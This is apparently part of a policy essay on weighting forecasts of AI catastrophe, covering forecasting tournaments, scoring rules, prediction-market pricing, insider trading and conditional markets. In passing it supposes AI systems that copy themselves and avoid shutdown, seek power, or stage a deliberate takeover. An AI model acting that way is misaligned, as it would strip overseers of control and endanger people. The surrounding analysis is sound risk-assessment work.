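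After four months of discussion, the superforecasters still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views. Conditions for persuasion were not ideal, because about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some who stayed were tired of the project by the time the two groups met.

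The groups disagreed about more than how soon advanced AI will arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and talked by video and online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%, not far from where they had started, and many participants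 did not attribute their changes to the discussions.

The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. On average, then, they expected the answer to change their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. For the median pair of participants, resolving one of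 the top cruxes would be expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points.

Most of the gap came from expectations about the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals.

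One commenter on the project said that an argument is probably weak if it can't persuade people with good forecasting records. This is a fair point, but the organisers had recruited these sceptics because they disagreed strongly with the other side. The 2022 tournament is better evidence for the commenter's view, because its superforecasters weren't persuaded either, and the organisers hadn't picked them for their opinions on AI.

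### Who has been right so far

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to four AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
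| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Yet across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Climate experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture.

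An official could still use the AI results to adjust the weights. The experts had rated each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that treats the outcomes as independent, when they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models. If the four outcomes are treated as a single piece of evidence, the experts' weight rises from 50% to somewhere between 68% and 79%, and the linear pool of the two extinction estimates rises from 1.7% to between 2.2% and 2.4%. Even this small change is justified only if people who foresaw the progress of AI also understand its dangers better.

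Choosing the right group mattered much less than combining the forecasts. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Skill makes some difference, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and a forecaster can score well on such questions without much insight.

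The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they can't soon be proven wrong. That may be part of the explanation, but an unbiased person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would give the same pattern of answers.

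### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on several benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

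Wave 8 of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

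*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon kept that pace after May, it was around 10 hours by late November. The median superforecaster had expected it to reach 8 hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

That is an extrapolation, and the underlying measurements are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed them to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The evidence against the panel's forecasts of growth therefore seems stronger than any evidence based on a particular number of hours.

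People can also dismiss a forecast too early. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had introduced new and harder tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast looks better now than it did in March.

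Wave 8 shows the risk of using old results to set weights for whole groups. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By 2026, they expected slightly faster progress than experts. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. An official who gave superforecasters less weight because of their 2022 forecasts would have been correcting for a tendency they no longer showed.

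### The biological risk forecasts

Other forecasts concern harm more directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

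Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

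A later survey casts doubt on the fivefold increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, after o3 had already passed the virology test. If people thought this result multiplied the risk by five, the median answer should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3% again. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different and the definition also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But it suggests that people may say a result would greatly raise their estimate of the risk, then barely change that estimate when the result arrives.

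The same 77 people predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. The table shows the share who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
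| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters overestimated AI. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the samples were small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. So an official who weights forecasters by how well they predicted AI benchmarks would favour the experts, while one who uses the laboratory trial would favour the superforecasters. The trial measured something closer to actual harm, but it is a single result from AI models that are now old.

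Parry and colleagues found only a weak link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. After learning the results, the respondents as a whole lowered their median to 0.2%, and their forecasts moved closer together. Unlike participants in the debates about extinction, they had a measurement to discuss.

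### How to turn accuracy into weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model for subjects such as nuclear reactor safety, where data are scarce and decisions can't wait. The analyst asks each expert test questions whose answers are known or soon will be. For each question, the expert gives a low, middle and high value, which they believe have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the true answer. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

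Let *N* be the number of test questions, *pᵢ* the expected share of answers in range *i*, and *sᵢ* the actual share. The analyst calculates

2*N* × (*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)).

The calibration score *C* is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score *I* is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise be right by being vague. The expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I* if *C* is above a cutoff, and zero otherwise. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions in a linear pool.

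Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 and a score of 0.0018. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high because of narrower ranges, the first expert gets about 230 times the weight. In practice, the method often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people.

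The fairest way to compare Cooke's performance weights with equal weights is to use questions that did not help set the weights. When Robert Clemen did this in 2008, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Abigail Colson and Cooke later tested 33 more recent studies with a different method, and performance weights did better in 26. This is good evidence that performance weights can help when the test questions resemble the real ones. But researchers usually measure success with the same calibration and information scores that determine the weights, and they can rarely check the forecasts that mattered to the client.

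Past Brier scores offer a simpler method that suits yes-or-no questions. If *Bᵢ* is a person's average Brier score, that person's weight can be

(1/*Bᵢ*)/(1/*B*₁ + … + 1/*Bₙ*).

Scores are comparable only if everyone answered the same questions or the organisers compare each person with others on each question, because people who choose easy questions get better scores. If weights are inversely proportional to scores, scores of 0.15 and 0.20 give weights of 57% and 43%. If these two people gave the 25% and 0.1% estimates of AI catastrophe, the linear pool would be 14.3% if the person who said 25% had the better score, and 10.8% if the other did. With equal weights it would be 12.55%. Organisers can raise the scores to a power to favour the best forecasters more, but the result then depends more on differences that may be luck. Metaculus's own combined forecast also extremizes, so its success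 doesn't show how much such weights help.

Neither method can use questions about 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes the kind of tournament held in 2022, says debates about the long term have stalled because people lack reliable ways to weigh conflicting claims. Reciprocal scoring is one attempt to solve this problem. Each participant gives a forecast and also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say. A simple version of the penalty is (*g* − *m*)², where *g* is the participant's guess at the others' median forecast and *m* is the actual median. The idea is that if everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for it too.

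The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. The table compares the median forecasts of the top-scoring fifth of each group with those of the whole group.

| Event by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top superforecasters | All AI experts | Top AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

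Counting only the top scorers would reduce the experts' extinction estimate by a factor of about twelve, but only five AI experts were in that group. No one can yet tell whether this would be more accurate than weighting everyone equally, because the outcome is unknown. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones.

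There is good reason to distrust the lower figures. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and many of them already knew each other's views. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried others were, which lowered their scores. But someone who puts the risk at 30% and wrongly assumes that most colleagues agree may still be right about the risk.

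### Does a good record carry over to extinction?

Weighting extinction forecasts by forecasters' track records makes sense only if forecasting skill lasts, the available questions can measure it, and it carries over to rare events decades away. The weighting also won't change the combined estimate unless skilled forecasters give different answers from everyone else.

The evidence that forecasting skill lasts is good. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, far more than would be expected by chance.

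Measuring one person's skill is harder. Suppose one forecaster has a true average Brier score of 0.15 and another 0.17, and the gap between their scores on a single question typically varies by about 0.15. Over 38 independent questions, the worse forecaster would get the better average score about one time in five. It would take around 150 questions to reduce that to one in twenty. An organiser can use a short test to identify poor forecasters, but not to rank good ones.

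There is very little evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to distant events. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. This suggests specialist knowledge can help for decades on some subjects. But forecasters could study countries that had already acquired nuclear weapons, whereas there is no past case of extinction from AI.

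A good Brier score is also almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. Someone may have learned from years of feedback to tell 30% from 40%, yet have had no practice with such small probabilities.

In the tournament, the more accurate participants were about as worried about long-term risk as the less accurate ones. Weighting their forecasts by accuracy would therefore leave the combined estimate of that risk much the same, whether or not their skill carries over to long-term questions. The lack of correlation isn't proof that skill doesn't carry over, because nobody knows the right answers for 2100. With only 38 questions, a modest correlation could also have gone unnoticed.

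Good forecasters don't all give low estimates, either. In 2022, eleven people with strong records on public forecasting platforms gave a combined 25% chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI first. Takeover is a different event from extinction, but this estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with good forecasting records tend to share the sceptics' view.

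For extinction risk, it is better to weight well-informed experts and experienced forecasters equally than by their scores on short-term questions. For AI progress over the next few years, past accuracy on similar questions is relevant, and organisers should weight forecasters by it if this produces more accurate forecasts than equal weights in later rounds.

### Who chose the experts, and what do they stand to gain?

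Whoever recruits a panel decides how many forecasters hold each view, so weighting their forecasts equally doesn't make the panel neutral. The organisers of the 2022 tournament approached organisations that work on existential risk, universities and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major threat. The eleven forecasters who gave a combined 25% included five who had not been deeply involved in that movement before joining the group, and those five gave 14%.

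A study's funder can also help recruit its forecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration, and its staff referred some of the concerned experts to the organisers. Others came through the effective altruism community. This was a sensible way to recruit, since the organisers wanted people who were worried about AI. But because these experts were chosen for being worried, their 20% estimate shouldn't count as the view of AI experts in general.

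Forecasters may also have a personal interest in the answer. An AI company employee who owns shares in the company could lose money if high estimates lead to strict rules, or gain if those rules keep out smaller competitors. A safety researcher's job depends on people taking the danger seriously. A superforecaster risks little by giving a very low estimate, because if humanity dies out, no one will be left to score it. These interests don't all bias estimates in the same direction, so an official can't correct for them with a standard adjustment.

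Organisers can ask forecasters to declare their employers, shareholdings and funders, and publish the combined estimate with and without those who have a direct stake. This is better than excluding everyone with a conflict of interest, which would remove many of the people who know most about unreleased models. Organisers can also limit the total weight of people from any one company or funder. They should set these rules before seeing the forecasts, because someone who knows that one set of weights gives 2.0% and another gives 9.8% can choose the weights that produce the answer they want.

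## How much weight should a market price carry?

A prediction market weights people by how much they bet. Nobody has to recruit a panel or score past forecasts, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by trading against it if they are right. These are good reasons to take prices seriously on many subjects. But a price can be read as a probability only under certain conditions, and questions about AI catastrophe violate several of them.

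### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose sceptics who put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned forecasters who put it at 25% trade shares that pay a dollar if one happens. Each side has half the money, and we ignore for now whether anyone could collect. The price then depends on how boldly they bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start with moderately cautious traders, for whom an extra dollar is worth half as much once they have twice the money. The price then equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is a linear pool. In this example it is 12.55 cents, but it would be 2.6 cents if the sceptics had nine-tenths of the money.

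*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) assumes instead that traders don't mind risk and stake their whole budget on whichever side looks profitable. With equal money on each side, the price is then 25 cents, because at any lower price the concerned group would want more "yes" shares than the sceptics' money could match. If the sceptics had nine-tenths of the money, the price would be 10 cents. So the same beliefs and budgets can produce a price of 2.6 cents or 10 cents, depending on traders' attitude to risk.

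Under Manski's assumptions, a price of 5 cents means only that 5% of traders put the event's probability above 5%. If the price is *π*, the average belief can lie anywhere between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*², which for 5 cents is between 0.25% and 9.75%. The average is near the bottom of that range if 95% of traders put the probability at zero and the rest put it slightly above 5%, and near the top if 5% are certain of the event and the rest put it slightly below 5%.

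Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that Manski chose an extreme case. When beliefs are spread over about ten percentage points, they find that the price is typically within a point of the average belief. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also attributes much of Manski's result to leaving out risk aversion. All three are probably right about elections, where a price of 55 cents can be off by a point without misleading anybody. But when the price is two cents, a one-point error is half the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that the gap between price and average belief is largest near zero and grows as beliefs spread out, and beliefs about AI catastrophe are both low and widely spread.

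Trading costs make low prices even less precise. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 1.5% chance that the company would be worth less than $1.25 trillion. A "yes" share cost 2.4 cents and a "no" share 99.4 cents, and buying "no" at 99.4 is equivalent to selling "yes" at 0.6. The displayed 1.5% was the midpoint between 0.6 and 2.4. Anyone whose estimate lay between 0.6% and 2.4% had no reason to trade, so the price was consistent with probabilities that differ by a factor of four. A fee of half a cent per share would have widened the range to 0.1% to 2.9%.

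Bettors also tend to pay too much for long shots. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured this on 353 million trades from Kalshi and Polymarket by multiplying the log-odds of each price by the factor that best matched the outcomes. A factor above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%. Across Kalshi's subjects, the average factor rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month before. For political contracts more than a month from closing, it was 1.73, which would turn a price of 5 cents into a probability of about 0.6%. For entertainment, it was 0.96, which would give 5.6%.

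These conversions ignore a second term in Le's formula, and perhaps half of the variation between factors is noise. Le sorts Kalshi's contracts into six subjects, none of which is technology, so we don't know which factor suits a question about AI. The analysis also leaves out prices below 5 cents, where most estimates of AI catastrophe lie. An official has good reason to think a long-dated price of a few cents is too high, but no reliable way to work out by how much.

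### The cost of waiting

Long shots can stay overpriced because correcting the price ties up money. Suppose "yes" shares in an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 cost 5 cents, and a trader is certain it won't happen. Buying "no" for 95 cents would earn her 1.3% a year. If a safe bond pays 4%, she buys the bond and the price stays at 5 cents.

She will buy "no" only if it costs less than 1/1.04⁴ of a dollar, or 85.5 cents. The table shows the same calculation for other deadlines, counting from the end of 2026.

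| Deadline | Most she would pay for "no" | Price that "yes" can reach before she trades |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 96.2 cents | 3.8 cents |
| End of 2030 | 85.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| End of 2050 | 39.0 cents | 61.0 cents |
| End of 2100 | 5.5 cents | 94.5 cents |

Prices won't necessarily rise to these limits, because people who buy "yes" also forgo interest on their money. But when a price is below its limit, even someone who is certain that it is too high can't profit by holding "no" until the question resolves. For questions about 2100, almost every possible price is below the limit.

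An exchange can solve this problem by paying interest on money held in bets, as Kalshi began to do in 2024. This largely restores traders' incentive to correct the price of a bet on a disaster that most people would survive.

### Why extinction markets are biased

The forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that a "yes" bet on extinction can never pay out, so interest on the stake doesn't help anyone who makes one. A "no" bet pays in every world where its holder can spend money. If the market paid interest on stakes, profit-seeking traders would push the price of extinction towards zero even if they all thought extinction was 25% likely.

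Without interest, hardly anyone has a financial reason to hold either side until the end. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes this point about Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana. "No" holders could earn more in other markets, so the prices behave more like opinion polls. A commenter on *AI doom markets* calls such questions "mana-weighted polls". Somebody can still profit by buying "yes" and selling it after a frightening headline, but that is a bet on how other traders will react.

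A loan from a doubter to a believer avoids part of the problem, because the believer gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan expects to be repaid, which would earn him about 5.5% a year above inflation.

A probability is hard to infer from these terms. If Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030, after inflation, as much as a dollar in 2017, the deal was worthwhile only if he put the chance of doom above 50%. If he needed money so badly in 2017 that a dollar then was worth more to him than two in 2030, the deal was worthwhile at any probability. And if a bank would have lent to him at a lower rate, the bank's loan was better however likely doom was, because he wouldn't have had to repay that after the end of the world either.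 The lender also has to trust the borrower, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Such loans fairly test whether two people mean what they say, but they would be a poor basis for a public price.

Another fix is to ask people in the future to judge the risk. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* relies on a poll of experts in 2100, who would say what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a worse fate, before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, with 17 traders. The poll can take place only if humanity survives, and experts who know that it did may underestimate the danger. Traders would also have to wait more than seventy years and trust whoever ran the poll.

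Scrooge McDuck proposes asking about smaller disasters instead, since people would survive to settle the bets, and extrapolating from them. The frequency of wars and plagues tends to fall with their size in a fairly regular way. If AI disasters follow a similar curve, a market on AI incidents that kill a hundred or a thousand people could help estimate the risk of larger ones. That may be true of accidents in hospitals or power grids, but it is much less plausible for a deliberate takeover by an AI system, which might cause no small disasters first.

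### Prices and forecasts on current questions

In 2024, the Metaculus user lbiii opened the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* Manifold has a close counterpart, which Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists as "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100". The table also includes a conditional question from Metaculus, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths, and two real-money questions about Anthropic. The 40% price comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A dash means that the figure is missing or doesn't apply.

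| Platform and stakes | Question | Figure | People | Amount traded | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, unpaid | Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals? | 2% | 76 | – | 29 October 2025 |
| Metaculus, unpaid | Would an AI catastrophe, if one happens, cut the world's population by at least 95%? | 30% | 329 | – | 20 June 2026 |
| Manifold, play money | Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100 | 14% | 814 | 4.2 million mana | 12 June 2026 |
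| Manifold, play money | Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths? | 78% for all dates up to 2100 | 8 | 338 mana | February 2026 |
| Polymarket, real money | Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month | 40% | – | – | 10 October 2026 |
| Polymarket, real money | What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be? ($1.50 to $1.75 trillion) | 65.5% | – | $67,976 | 4 November 2026 |

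Manifold's event, extinction, would also take the population below 5,000, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet Manifold's figure is seven times as high. The dates are nearly eight months apart, but the most likely explanation is that different people answered and none of them had much to gain from being right. Accrue also puts a dollar sign in front of the 4.2 million mana, which could lead a busy reader to think traders had bet millions of real dollars on extinction.

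On Metaculus, jzima (2017) asks about human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the forecast was 1% in November 2025. That doesn't contradict the 2% for AI, since an outcome with a few thousand survivors would count for one question but not the other. The Metaculus forecast of extinction within five years of AGI also rose, from 1% in October 2024 to 2% a year later. That question has so few forecasters that a handful of new ones could produce the change.

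The real-money questions are about a company's plans and its share price. US law lets the regulator that oversees Kalshi block contracts on terrorism, assassination and war, which may discourage the exchange from listing questions about mass death. Even if it listed them, bettors still couldn't collect if humanity went extinct.

### Should deeper markets count for more?

The argument for weighting prices by liquidity is that deep markets attract informed traders and cost more to manipulate. Two studies of the 2024 US elections seem to disagree about whether this works. One of them, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), found that Polymarket and Kalshi both predicted the national presidential race better than every poll-based model. Polymarket, which handled far more political trading than Kalshi, had the better Brier score in every state compared.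 Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites Clinton and Huang's analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle, which found the opposite order. Polymarket did better than chance in 67% of its markets and Kalshi in 78%, while PredictIt, a much smaller exchange that capped how much each person could bet, did best.

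The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Clinton and Huang counted how often each exchange's markets favored the eventual outcome, and each exchange chose its own questions, so one that listed many obscure contests could look less accurate. When the exchanges were compared on the same questions, the deeper one was slightly more accurate. That comparison is a better test of whether liquidity improves accuracy, although it comes from a single election in which the state results were closely linked.

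Le's data cast doubt on the idea that big bettors are better informed. On Kalshi, prices in political trades of more than 100 contracts were less well calibrated than prices in single-contract trades. The pattern did not appear reliably on Polymarket, and trade size made little difference in other subjects. The data do not show why the pattern occurred.

Trading volume also rises with publicity. Polymarket advertised its 40% chance of an Anthropic pause on X, and 24/7 Wall St. told investors that the figure was "far too high" to ignore because people had bet real money on it. The article didn't say how much they had bet, or what would count as a pause. Coverage like this can draw in more bettors, and a formula based on volume would then give the price more weight even if the new bettors knew nothing.

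Weighting the forecasts on the two extinction questions by number of participants would give (814 × 14% + 76 × 2%)/890, or 13%. The Metaculus forecast would hardly count, although nothing suggests that Manifold's traders know more about extinction. It is better to use liquidity as a minimum requirement. An official can ignore prices that a small bet could move, then give the rest equal weight unless results on similar questions justify different weights.

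### Manipulation and inside information

Markets with little trading are easy to manipulate. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed bets at random to shift prices in 817 Manifold markets. The effect faded over time but was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. These findings are the best argument for a minimum level of liquidity, though Manifold uses play money and people may correct prices faster when they trade for real money. A company facing a vote on AI regulation could decide it is worth losing a few thousand dollars to keep the price of a market on AI risk low.

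Insider trading has already occurred in prediction markets about AI companies. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm looked at signs such as account age and bet size, so some of the flagged traders may have been lucky.

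In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using internal data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million in under two months. The bets were on which celebrities would top Google's yearly search rankings, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). The case doesn't involve AI risk, but it shows how much an employee can stake on a company's secrets.

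Insiders can make a price more accurate, and some economists would welcome them for that. But insiders profit most when others don't notice them. In May 2023, several people who knew in advance about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk bet on a Manifold question about whether such a statement would appear by the end of the month. Some agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying at a low price. For a time the price was close to even odds, although much of the buying came from people who knew the statement was coming. An employee could also change the outcome of a bet by delaying a product or leaking a document.

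### Questions that markets can answer

Markets can help a regulator most with events that people will survive and that will be settled within about a year. Examples are whether Congress will pass a particular bill, whether a company will report a serious incident by December, and whether a model will reach a stated score on a named test. Insiders may know something about each of these, and traders soon find out whether they were right. Even then, judging by the table of deadlines, a regulator can read a one-year price below about 4 cents only as "unlikely", unless the exchange pays interest.

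Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that disputes over wording can spoil the answers. An agency could deal with both problems by writing its own question, naming the document that will settle it, and paying for the market's initial liquidity. The subsidy gives informed people money to win by trading, and it needn't be large compared with the cost of an expert panel.

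### What a conditional price leaves out

A conditional market estimates how likely an event is if something else happens, and normally refunds all bets if it doesn't. Such markets can mislead a government that uses them to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without a new law and choose the safer option. For example, in May 2026 Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave a 45% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people if someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050, and 13% if nobody does. Only two people had traded, with play money, so the numbers mean little. Even if they were reliable, they wouldn't show that shutting down a power-seeking AI is dangerous, because a shutdown would be evidence that such systems exist.

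The same thing can happen in a deep market with perfectly informed traders. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. If it is, the government passes a licensing law 80% of the time, and the law cuts the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 30%. If AI is safe, the law passes 10% of the time, and there is no catastrophe either way.

The law passes in 31% of cases, and in 7.2% of all cases it passes and a catastrophe follows, so the price conditional on the law is 7.2/31, or 23%. The price without the law is 3/69, or 4%. Both prices are correct, but they make the law appear to raise the risk more than fivefold even though it reduces the risk.

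Traders' estimates would measure the law's effect if the government decided by lottery, because traders could then learn nothing about the danger from the decision. A legislature is unlikely to pass a licensing law that way, but a regulator might choose at random which companies to audit first and open a market on incidents at audited and unaudited companies. When a decision can't be made at random, officials should ask forecasters directly what would happen if the government imposed the law regardless of the evidence, and why.

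### What interest rates imply about AI

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and some economists have tried to infer AI risk from them. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and that people who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Either belief, if widely held, should raise real interest rates (rates after expected inflation). Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years.

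The interest-rate argument partly avoids the problem that nobody can collect on a bet on extinction, because someone who expects extinction can borrow and spend beforehand. Someone who expects other investors to become worried can also bet on rising rates and collect while everyone is alive. The paper supports the link between expectations and rates with evidence that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

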